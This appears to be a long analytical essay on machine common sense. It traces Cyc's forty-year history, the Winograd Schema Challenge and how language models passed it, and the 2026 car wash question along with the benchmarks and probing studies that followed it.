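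Cyc's engineers also had trouble with speed. They wanted a language that could express statements such as "one government hopes another believes that a third is planning something", but a general method for drawing conclusions in such a language is extremely slow. So they wrote special-purpose reasoners, including one for questions such as whether Austin is in the Milky Way and another for quadratic equations. They had 20 of these by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat admitted in a footnote that the general theorem prover had timed out on over a million queries in a row, and that his team had quietly switched it off about ten years earlier.

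This also counts against Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 claim that intelligent behavior needs no sophisticated new control structure because a standard program could apply the knowledge. They could reply that a special-purpose reasoner is itself a piece of knowledge, but then their estimate left out a lot of knowledge.

### What forty years of work produced

By the time of WIRED's interview with him, *CYC-O* (1994), Lenat had raised his estimate of the number of rules needed from one million to two million and then to four million. He said that his team had "drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are" and would have to add 20 to 40 million more items over the next decade. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a hundred person-years of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms.

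Cyc had taken 2,000 person-years of labor by 2023, according to Lenat and Marcus. The cost and final size figures below come from Yuxi Liu's archival history of the project, which mjtsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*.

| | Forecast in 1987 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on hand entry | about 10 years | nearly 40 years |
| Labor | about 200 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
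| Cost | about $50 million | about $200 million |
| Size | under 1 million frames | about 30 million assertions |

The sizes are not directly comparable, since one frame holds several assertions. But Cyc never reached the stage where it could gain knowledge mainly by reading instead of having people type it in. In 2023 its staff still checked every new axiom by hand, and Lenat and Marcus conceded that Cyc's grasp of English was often not good enough.

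Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and showed why it had picked each patient. In another project with the clinic, researchers had statistical links between patients' mutations and diseases, but most of the links were spurious. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for example from a mutation through a protein to early osteoporosis. Some chains predicted something else about the patient, which the researchers could check. These are useful jobs, but they depend heavily on specialist knowledge and don't show that Cyc had a child's common sense.

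It is hard to say how much common sense Cyc has. Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation and that the project had silently dropped its original goal of encoding 400 encyclopedia articles. They also complained that outsiders could not tell how much of the content was common sense and how much was about medical records or terrorism. They cite researchers who tried the version licensed for research and found over 20,000 contexts, some nested up to 50 levels deep and some almost empty.

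Later verdicts on Cyc differ more in tone than in substance. Liu says flatly that it failed. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it "a magnificent experiment" and mentions that he had never managed to use it. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, praises Lenat as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to Lenat's aims, describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm and suggests that this was partly because the system was closed.

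### Cyc and language models

Shortly before he died, Lenat proposed with Gary Marcus that Cyc and language models should be used together. The models of 2023 made mistakes that no person would. For example, ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc could check a model's statements and supply a traceable argument for those that passed. It could also generate millions or billions of sentences to train models on, including truths too obvious to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe.

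The model, in turn, could translate English into CycL. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about whether you had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked impressive at first, but they then noticed that it had the date touching the object. Lenat and Marcus thought that Cyc might be able to repair such faulty translations more easily than it could start from English. Lenat had forecast 36 years earlier that Cyc itself would read in its second stage, and he was now proposing to give much of that work to a language model.

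They reported no experiment in which such a combination beat a language model alone. They blamed the models' errors on a lack of reasoning, but developers have since trained models to reason, and current ones handle questions like the one about Romeo without Cyc. The case for a checkable chain of argument is stronger, since a model's account of how it reached an answer may not be accurate. But this argument is about making AI trustworthy, and AGI could arrive without being trustworthy.

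### Asking the public

Lenat paid experts to write common sense down. Open Mind Common Sense, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 1999, relied on volunteers on the web instead, and over 15,000 of them contributed more than a million facts in English. Its developers turned these facts into ConceptNet, a network of words and phrases joined by labeled links, such as "person" *desires* "eat".

Davis and Marcus found most of the individual facts sensible but the network as a whole too muddled to reason with. "Cook" stood for a profession in one link and an activity in another. Both "cook" and "cake" were linked to "satisfy hunger" by *used for*, so a robot trying to feed its owner might cook a person. Each link also joined only two items, so the network could record that a restaurant satisfies hunger and that it makes money, but not that the customers get the food and the owner gets the money.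 Experts could have fixed these problems, but the project used volunteers to avoid the cost of that kind of work.

### Five obstacles, and what became of them

Davis and Marcus named five obstacles to automating common sense. Language models have bypassed most of them, usually without solving them.

One obstacle was that researchers had barely studied many everyday subjects, such as folk biology and social institutions, so they had no theories of them to write down. Language models managed without such theories, and researchers still lack good ones for most of these subjects.

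Another problem was that ordinary situations can be logically complicated. In *The Godfather*, a film producer wakes up to find his horse's severed head in his bed. Viewers see at once that it is a threat, but to explain why, Davis and Marcus had to describe several layers of what one person foresaw another would realize. Language models explain such scenes easily. Explaining this one proves little, since so many people have written about it, but models can also explain the point of a threat in a story that a user has just made up.

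Commonsense reasoning is also nearly always plausible rather than certain, and it takes many forms, from default assumptions to arguing from similar cases. Nobody had a way to combine these forms. Language models switch between them freely, and a model that has concluded that Tweety the bird can fly will retract that when told Tweety is a penguin. Unlike Cyc, a model keeps no explicit record of which conclusions rest on which assumptions, so it may retract one conclusion but not another that depended on it. In practice this obstacle is mostly gone, though there is no formal guarantee that a model's conclusions will stay consistent.

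The difficulty of choosing the right level of abstraction has largely disappeared. Someone writing a rule that a pin makes a hole in a carrot has to decide whether it should also cover a nail in wood, a finger through a knitted mitten, or a pin in water, where the hole fills at once. Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit all these cases without anyone having to state the rule.

The remaining obstacle is the "long tail", the vast number of situations that each come up very rarely. Davis and Marcus pointed out that anyone understands "moldy blueberry soda" at once, although hardly anyone has ever written it. Language models understand it too, so they have reduced the problem considerably. But they can still miss an obvious condition in an unusual situation, especially when the question doesn't mention that condition.

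Davis and Marcus also gave a financial reason. Partial common sense is of little use, so a project like Cyc pays off only near the end, and software developers prefer work that pays at every stage. Language models changed this too, because a model with patchy common sense could still draft emails and write code, and the income from each model helped pay for the next.

### Too little knowledge, the wrong kind, or no body

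Lenat always explained Cyc's slow progress by saying that the system needed more knowledge. No result could disprove this explanation. He could give it at one million rules and again at 30 million, and without an outside test nobody could tell whether *r*(*K*) was rising.

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought that Cyc had the wrong kind of representation. In *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991), a reply to Lenat and Feigenbaum, he complained that they had jumped from broad intuitions about knowledge to a detailed plan for a program without working out what it takes for a symbol to mean something. What a sentence means depends on who uses it, where and for what, and he thought the plan did not adequately account for this. Cyc's thousands of contexts partly answer the objection, but somebody has to write each context down too.

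Hubert Dreyfus argued that most common sense is skill rather than a set of facts. People know how to sit on a chair because they have bodies that bend and have grown up among people who sit. If you write the skill down as facts, you need more facts about when the first ones apply, with no obvious end.

Language models support part of each view. Lenat was right that broad knowledge matters and that a system with enough of it can go on to learn more. Like Bar-Hillel and McCarthy, he was wrong to assume that people would have to write the initial knowledge by hand. The 1987 paper includes "If only our neural net were big enough" in a mocking list of wishes held by researchers who look for a shortcut. Smith and Dreyfus were right to doubt that a machine should hold common sense as explicit sentences, because a language model holds it in billions of numbers that nobody can read off as facts. But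 the models acquired it from sentences, which is awkward for Dreyfus's claim that the skill can't be put into words.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought Cyc needed a body. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that intelligence must be built from sensing and acting in the physical world, and that a robot that can look at the world has much less need for a stored description of it. Lenat and Feigenbaum had already answered that a program needs to reason about perception and movement only well enough to understand people who perceive and move. Yet they also observed that the metaphors in ordinary writing eventually come down to bodily ideas such as up, cold and pain, which supports Brooks's view more than theirs.

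Language models trained only on text can predict that a dropped glass will probably break, which is evidence against the strong version of Brooks's view. These models may still lack physical knowledge that people rarely put into words, and some developers are trying to supply it by training models on video.

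## The Winograd Schema Challenge and how it was passed

Outsiders could never tell how much common sense Cyc had, because nobody had given it a public test. In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a test that any program could take. It consists of questions about sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say which object is too big, and people know from experience that it is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase.

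Levesque called a pair of sentences like this a Winograd schema. The two sentences differ by one or two words, which change what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, whose work on language in the early 1970s included the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. According to *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, women were asking for the permit in Winograd's first version, and he pointed out that a translator into French would need to know who "they" were. This is the same difficulty as with the box that would not go into the cupboard.

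### Why the test seemed to require common sense

Levesque wanted to replace the Turing test. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, he, Davis and Morgenstern complain that the test rewards deception, since a machine has to invent personal details such as its height and parents. Programs can also dodge hard questions with jokes, and two judges may disagree about the same conversation. A Winograd schema question has two possible answers, only one of them correct, so marking it takes no judgment.

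The Winograd Schema Challenge excluded questions that a program could answer from word associations alone. For example, if a sentence says some women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program only needs to know that pills don't get pregnant. In another sentence, a racecar zoomed past a school bus because "it" was going so fast. A program could choose the racecar because the word is associated with "fast", so the racecar was replaced with a delivery truck. The questions were meant to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably answer them.

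The examiners would then pick one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will choose the suitcase whether the last word is "big" or "small", so it will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, and will average 50%. So will any other trick that ignores the changed word. Levesque and his co-authors argued that to do better, a program has to work out what is going on, using the background knowledge that something doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small. They described using knowledge in this way as what "we informally call thinking".

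The strongest form of their claim was that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is very probably thinking in the full sense that people do. This is close to the completeness claim. They preferred to defend a weaker version, that such a machine would be doing something we would take as a sign of thinking in a person. They expected the winning program to follow McCarthy's approach and reason from knowledge written in a formal language, but added that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

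Their argument rules out simple tricks, but it doesn't show that common sense is the only other way to answer correctly. A program might respond to the changed word because of patterns in language too complicated for the question's writer to notice.

### From guessing to 90 percent

Good schemas are hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of the published ones, managed about three an hour. In "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner", "he" is clearly Bill. But if "jealous" is changed to "pleased", "he" could be either man, so the pair doesn't work as a schema. The standard set contains only 273 sentences.

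The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. The organizers started with 60 pronoun questions based on existing texts. These questions are easier to collect because they don't need a twin. In one such passage, from a children's book, Mama sits down beside Sarah, "she" strokes "her" hair, and the child weeps. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that six systems entered and the best one got 58%. Most of the others had only the knowledge needed for examples the organizers had already published, so they did no better than chance on new ones.

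Language models took a different approach. A language model can assign a probability to any piece of text, so a program can put each noun in place of the pronoun and compare two quantities:

P("is too big" | "… because the trophy") and P("is too big" | "… because the suitcase")

Here "…" stands for the first half of the sentence, and the program picks whichever noun makes the ending more probable. This method reached 63.7% on the 273 sentences in 2018. In May 2019 the graduate student Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% by giving a model called BERT extra training on pronoun questions. By November a related model, RoBERTa, had reached 90.1%. In most studies, people score between 92% and 97%. The language researcher Ed Hovy had told Morgenstern in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to beat the test.

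### WinoGrande

RoBERTa got its 90.1% after training on a much larger set of similar questions, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) describe in *WinoGrande*. They suspected that people who write schemas leave clues in them without noticing. They paid crowd workers to write 77,000 questions, had other workers check them, and threw out about a third. Then they used a program called AFLITE to find and remove questions with hidden clues. It works as follows:

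1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, set those aside, and use the trained model to turn each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Choose 10,000 of these at random, train a very simple classifier to predict the right answer from the numbers, and try it on the rest. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
3. For each question, work out what share of the classifiers got it right, counting only those that had not trained on it. Discard the 500 questions with the highest shares, as long as the share is at least 75%.
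4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round finds fewer than 500 questions to discard.

This left 12,282 questions. In one pair that the program removed, a monkey loves playing with some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can get both right by matching "exciting" with "loves" and "dull" with "ignores".

RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test and people scored 94.0%. The 15-point gap suggests that RoBERTa's score on the original set overstated its common sense, but this evidence is limited because the filter used RoBERTa's own representations of the questions. It therefore removed questions that RoBERTa could answer easily, whether it had relied on a clue or understood them. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020) warn in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* that questions filtered this way may be hard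 only for the model used in the filtering. Within two years another model, UNICORN, had reached 91.3% on the filtered test.

The scores below come from Kocijan and colleagues and from Sakaguchi and colleagues, except GPT-4's, which Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) cite in *WinoWhat*.

| | Year | Original set | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | | 50% | 50% |
| Rule-based program with web searches | 2018 | 57.1% | 49.6% |
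| GPT-2 | 2019 | 70.7% | |
| BERT with extra pronoun training | 2019 | 72.5% | |
| RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande | 2019 | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| UNICORN | 2021 | | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | | 87.5% |
| People | | 92.1–96.5% | 94.0% |

Developers now rarely report scores on the original set. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 200 of its questions for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and removed five bad ones. Of the remaining 195, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got three wrong (98.5% correct) and OpenAI's o1 got five wrong (97.4%). In a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink", most of the models tested wrongly took "it" to mean the pen instead of the coffee. These were the models of January 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

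### Word associations and leaked questions

Some of the original questions turned out not to be Google-proof. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often talk about repairing roofs but hardly ever about repairing trees. Other researchers found 37 such questions among the 273.

In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for clues that people might miss. They deleted both nouns from each sentence, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large", and tested a trained RoBERTa model on what remained. A person could only guess, but the model got 61%. When they kept only the part of the sentence with the pronoun, it got 65%. The model got 89.7% on the full sentences, so these clues explain only part of its score. Leaving out the 37 questions with obvious associations lowered that score by less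 than half a point.

Models may also have passed because their training data included the questions. Levesque and his co-authors had said the test would be Google-proof only if nobody had posted the answers on the web, but they put their own collection of questions online with the answers. Gevers and colleagues cite a finding that 58.2% of the original questions appear in RedPajama, a public collection of text for training language models.

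To measure how much this helped, Emami and colleagues searched the models' training text for sentences that resembled each question. RoBERTa correctly answered 91.7% of the 252 questions with a match and 85.7% (18) of the 21 without one, so two more right answers in the second group would have reversed the result. For BERT, the difference was about ten points and was based on larger groups. Exact copies of a question seemed to help less than similar sentences did, which makes sense because an exact copy leaves the pronoun just as ambiguous.

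It is also debatable whether learning from similar sentences counts as cheating. One of the matches was about a man who "couldn't lift it because it was so heavy". Reading many sentences like that is a good way to learn that heavy things are hard to lift.

Leakage matters less for WinoGrande because its test answers were kept private. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports little overlap between WinoGrande's questions and a large sample of web text, and Gevers and colleagues found that memorization had hardly any effect on scores. But every model they tested did worse when they reworded the questions, with the largest Llama 2 model falling from 78% to 70%. The rewording moved the blank to the end of the sentence, so they had to calculate the scores differently, and this may explain part of the drop.

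### Scoring the twins together

The usual score counts each sentence separately, so it makes no use of the design's best feature, the pairing of sentences. A program that understands why the trophy doesn't fit should get both sentences in the pair right, so Elazar and colleagues gave a point only when both answers were correct.

If a system gets 90% of single sentences right and its errors are independent, it will get both sentences in a twin pair right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). A system that guesses will get both right only 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). A program that always picks the nearest noun averages 50% on single sentences but never gets a pair right.

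On the original set, their RoBERTa model got 89.71% of single sentences right (244 of 272) and 79.41% of pairs (108 of 136), so its 28 errors fell in 28 different pairs. In each of those pairs, about a fifth of the total, it gave the same answer both times, as if the changed word made no difference. People would also score lower on pairs. Someone who gets 92% of single sentences right would get about 85% of pairs right if the errors were independent, so it is fairer to compare the model's 79% with 85% than with 92%.

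Models without special training on schemas did much worse. All six that Elazar and colleagues tested scored below 25% on pairs from WinoGrande, which can happen when a model tends to give the same answer to both questions in a pair. The researchers concluded that most of the progress came from training on thousands of practice questions, and that the models had learned little common sense from ordinary text. That conclusion was reasonable in 2021, but it did not hold for long. GPT-4 answered 87.5% of individual WinoGrande questions correctly after seeing only a few examples.

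### Faulty questions

Some questions are bad. Kocijan and colleagues found one in WinoGrande that gives away its answer by saying that a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths because the blank "were square". Gevers and colleagues rejected 82 of the 1,267 questions in WinoGrande's validation set, or about 6%, because they had grammatical errors or broke the rules for a schema. The original Winograd set is cleaner. Vendrow and colleagues attributed only 10% of models' errors on it to bad questions, compared with over half for most of the 15 benchmarks they checked.

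Commonsense benchmarks have multiplied, and by 2022 Davis had a list of 157. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Machine Commonsense* (2022) argues that researchers built many of them ad hoc, without a theory of what common sense includes. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists multiple-choice formats, leaked data and inconsistent human scores as common problems with reasoning benchmarks in general. A model's score on one of these tests alone is therefore weak evidence of how much common sense it has.

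### The verdict of the test's creators

Davis and Morgenstern helped create the challenge and later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* with Kocijan and colleagues, so they were partly acknowledging a failure of their own test. They had wanted a test that was easy for people, easy to mark, and adequate for measuring commonsense reasoning. The paper concludes that the challenge met the first two goals but not the third.

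They blame this mainly on the creators' assumption that a machine would have to use common sense to work out what "it" means, because people do. The test also covered too little. Only one schema involved reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs, and hardly any needed the sort of knowledge people get from knitting or farming. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any large set of short questions of a single type could test common sense properly.

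One proposed remedy was to make programs explain their answers. Charles Ortiz, another AI researcher, was among those who suggested this in 2013. Several early language models that chose the right noun failed to pick the right explanation. But *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) points out that listing possible explanations would make the questions even harder to write, and that explanations in a program's own words would be harder to mark.

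Kocijan and colleagues go further and say that success on the trophy sentence is "not even guaranteed to be progress" toward solving the larger problem. This now looks too pessimistic. Developers built later language models much as they had built RoBERTa, but with bigger networks and more text, and those models handle a far wider range of everyday questions. RoBERTa's score was an early sign that the method worked, though it did not show that the model had human common sense.

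### Was it only a bad test?

In 2019 RoBERTa came close to human scores on Winograd schemas, but it could not write a letter. If the schemas are a fair sample of commonsense tasks, the completeness claim is false, because a system can do nearly as well as people on such tasks without being an AGI. Defenders of the claim have to say that the schemas were a poor test of common sense, so RoBERTa never had human-level common sense.

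For RoBERTa, this reply is correct. The model had trained on about 40,000 practice questions, it ignored the crucial word in a fifth of the schemas, and nobody had shown that it could use what it had learned for anything except pronouns. People had also raised the objection before machines passed the challenge. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. The following year Craig Boutilier, another AI researcher, asked the creators whether passing their test would really be enough to convince them that a system was intelligent.

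Someone who cites a test while machines fail it and dismisses it once they pass can seem to be moving the goalposts, but the change is fair if they always considered passing necessary but not sufficient for thinking. Drivers have to pass an eyesight test, for example, but passing it doesn't show that they can drive. Levesque and his co-authors can't make this defense of Winograd schemas, because they had claimed that passing would show thinking. Davis and Morgenstern admitted that they had been wrong.

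It is also fair to replace an old test with a harder one. The organization ARC Prize has released three versions of its reasoning test. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a best score of 30.2% on the third version in July 2026, and ARC Prize's *Results* shows a score of 100% in November. It matters more whether people say beforehand what a pass would show and stick to that afterwards.

Kocijan and colleagues suggested that a more convincing test would have a system read a long document and answer open-ended questions in its own words, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both every day. Anyone who accepted those suggestions in 2022 should either count this as a pass or give a reason not to, other than the fact that machines have succeeded. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tests one possible reason, that models still overlook obvious conditions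 a question leaves unstated.

A more lasting problem with the completeness claim is that every test covers only part of common sense, so the claim's defenders can always say that the latest test was a poor stand-in for the whole. They could avoid this by requiring human-level performance on every commonsense task, in whatever form it comes up. But checking that would mean testing a system on so much of what people do that we could see directly whether it was an AGI. The claim would then not help us find a short exam that only a generally intelligent machine could pass, which is what Levesque wanted and what his test has since been assumed to be in some forecasting questions about AGI.

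## The car wash question and knowledge that models do not use

Language models passed the Winograd Schema Challenge years ago, but in February 2026 many of them failed a question about a car wash. A Mastodon user called Kévin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away. He asked whether to walk or drive, and all four told him to walk. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), the post drew 943 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News.

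The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. This requirement is a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that any sensible answer must respect. Some commenters compared the failure to the frame problem, by which they meant the difficulty of knowing which unstated facts matter. Bar-Hillel had raised a similar objection to McCarthy in 1958.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

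Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 models. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 gave the correct answer, "drive", when asked once. Opper then asked each model ten times. Five were right every time, 15 were right sometimes, and 33 were never right. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten.

The models also had to give reasons, which were often stranger than their answers. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" on the first run, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. It repeated this argument in all ten later runs but answered "walk" each time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that you might need to drive the car into the car wash, but still answered "walk". Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, got one of the five perfect scores,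 while Google's larger models of that generation failed. It may simply have been biased toward answering "drive", which a single question can't rule out.

The polling company Rapidata put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". They chose between two buttons and had no particular reason to think hard, so some probably pressed one at random. But random pressing alone would explain the result only if 57% of people did it, since half of those would be right by luck, so a fair number were probably misled by the short distance. Wunderlich notes that GPT-5 was about as reliable as the average person. The two figures measure different things, though, because GPT-5 changed its answer from one run to the next, while most people who said "drive" would presumably say it again the next day.

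Other critics blamed the wording. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". The question never says where the car is, but offering driving as an option suggests that it is at home, since its owner could not drive it to the car wash if it were already there. The models that answered "walk" talked about fuel, efficiency and the environment, and did not usually mention this ambiguity.

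Leading models now get the question right. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash* (July 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all said "drive", and Claude called it a "classic trick question". The models may have been exposed to discussion of it. In Opper's *I want to wash my car*, Perplexity's Sonar Pro cited coverage of the car wash test to support its answer, so the question has leaked much as the Winograd schemas did.

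Some models have done worse. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models discussed a car wash 50 meters away, and Grok, Claude Sonnet and Kimi said "walk". Variations on the question can also be hard. *The Model Says Walk*, a study of hidden constraints, asked ten models whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, and on average they said "drive" only 46% of the time.

### Larger sets of trick questions

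*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 questions in 20 categories, each built around one kind of mistake. One question asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters along the shore to get a boat repaired. Four Claude models scored between 74.3% and 80.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%, or 74.0% with extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it answers. The older GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini both scored 39.7%.

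The two hardest categories averaged 40%. One involves hidden physical constraints like the boat's, and the other involves people trying to observe something they couldn't see from where they are. The easiest category, exponential growth, averaged 95%.

Extended thinking raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about three points each. It helped most with indirect requests and sarcasm, but GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics questions fell by 26.7 points. Tang takes this as a sign that extended thinking can turn a correct initial answer into a wrong one. The sample is too small to support that. The paper says that each model answered every question ten times, but the results add up to 300 answers per model, or three per question. Each category has five questions and therefore 15 answers, so a drop of 26.7 points is a difference of four answers.

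Nobody gave the BrainBench questions to people, either. Every model got three of them wrong on every run, which could mean that those questions are very hard or that their official answers are wrong. One published example is whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider. The official answer is to call, but plenty of people would look it up on their phones.

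Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* describes the benchmark as 213 multiple-choice questions, with six options each, about space, time and social situations. Some are trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The first three model scores below come from SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* and its earlier versions. The last comes from Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), which records the September leaderboard.

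| | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2024 | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 76.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6% |
| Nine people | | 83.7% |

The official title is out of date now that models have caught up with people on this test. It isn't yet clear whether models have overtaken people, because each person answered only 25 questions, for 225 answers in all, and a sample that small has a margin of error of at least five points.

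### Facts that models know and do not use

A model that tells you to walk to the car wash may not know that the car has to be there, or may know this but fail to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two cases apart. They gave models a description that fit two scientists, followed by a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked which scientist it was. They also asked the models about the relevant facts separately.

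With little time to think, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 23.9% of the 2,925 questions wrong. In 61% of those errors, it had answered both separate questions correctly. When the prompt included the two scientists' profiles, the model got 0.17% wrong. It could usually recall the fact when asked and use it when given it, but it often failed to do both at once.

Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions with two options, one of them tempting but wrong. In one, someone reporting a toll error has to give the payroll office either the original receipt or a copy. Payroll scans receipts, so a copy is enough, and the toll agency insists on the original. A model chose to give payroll the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 3.6% of the questions wrong, GPT-5.2 got 8.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 16.2% and DeepSeek V3.2 got 36.4%. The ranking should be read with some caution, since a GPT model wrote the scenarios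 and Claude reworked them.

Their explanation is that models follow whichever association was more common in their training text. For the car wash, it can be written roughly as

P(walk | question) / P(drive | question) ≳ π(short distance, so walk) / π(car wash, so bring the car)

where π is how often each association appeared in training. People write about walking short distances far more than about having to take a car to a car wash, so "walk" wins. But the derivation assumes that the rest of the question doesn't change how plausible the two associations are relative to each other. That is very close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. The simplest version of the idea also failed a test. If models just preferred what they had read about most, they should have made more mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, and they made fewer.

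In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, padded with irrelevant numbers. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, objected properly to 54.8% of them. Models did worse when the requests contained more irrelevant numbers. The researchers then took cases in which four of the models had gone along with an impossible request and asked them about the underlying fact alone. Each model answered over 90% of these questions correctly.

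This evidence is weaker than it looks because Wu and colleagues retested only cases in which the model had mentioned the problem before going along with the request, so it obviously had the knowledge. They left out the cases in which it did not mention the problem.

### Four versions of each question

All these tests share a flaw. A model might say "drive" because it has realized that the car must be there, or because it thinks of driving as the safe answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, tried to tell these apart by writing each of 100 scenarios in four versions. For the car wash, they would look something like this:

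| Version | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Active | You want your car washed, and the car wash is close by. | Drive |
| Removed | You want to buy a gift card at the car wash, which is close by. | Walk |
| Explicit | As in Active, plus "The car has to be there to get washed." | Drive |
| Filler | As in Active, plus an irrelevant sentence of similar length. | Drive |

A model that understands the constraint should answer "drive" to the first and "walk" to the second. The filler version tests whether any improvement on the explicit version comes from the content of the added sentence or just from having an extra sentence.

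They gave the questions to 14 models, which fell into three groups. Seven did much better on Active than on Removed, so they were applying constraints that weren't there. Two did much better on Removed, so they were missing constraints that were. The other five did about equally well on both. Here are two models from each group:

| Model | Active | Removed | Explicit | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
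| Llama 4 Scout | 79% | 51% | 93% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 60% | 92% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 79% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76% | 77% | 94% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 77% | 87% | 94% | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69% | 87% | 86% | 63% |

Claude Opus 4.6 would look much better than GPT-5.4 on the usual kind of test, which includes only Active questions, but GPT-5.4 comes out ahead when the Removed questions are included. Stating the constraint helped every model. Adding an irrelevant sentence made all 14 worse, so part of the gap between the last two columns is due to that distraction.

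### Looking inside two models

Li and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B, whose parameters are public. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use the numbers at the end of a question to classify it as Active or Removed. The probe was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen and 88.0% for GPT-OSS. But its output correlated only weakly with the answer the model favored (0.13 for Qwen and 0.22 for GPT-OSS).

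Next they ran the Explicit version, copied the numbers from the layer where the probe worked best, and pasted them into the model while it was processing the Active version. In Qwen this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590 (an increase of 6.38 in log-odds). It had little effect on Removed questions, which suggests that the copied numbers did not just encode the answer "drive". In GPT-OSS it had almost no effect on either version. They concluded that both models contain the information, but that it fails to reach the point in the computation that determines the answer.

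There are two problems with this. First, the probe may have learned to recognize differences in wording instead. The scenarios came from an earlier benchmark called HOB, and *The Model Says Walk*, which has the same lead author, later checked 100 of HOB's pairs. The two versions differed by a small edit in only four pairs, and their lengths differed by ten words on average. Second, neither of the two models belongs to the largest group, which applies constraints too often.

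An experiment in *The Model Says Walk* avoids the problem with the pairs. The researchers asked seven models about a car wash at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, and measured how strongly each preferred walking:

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

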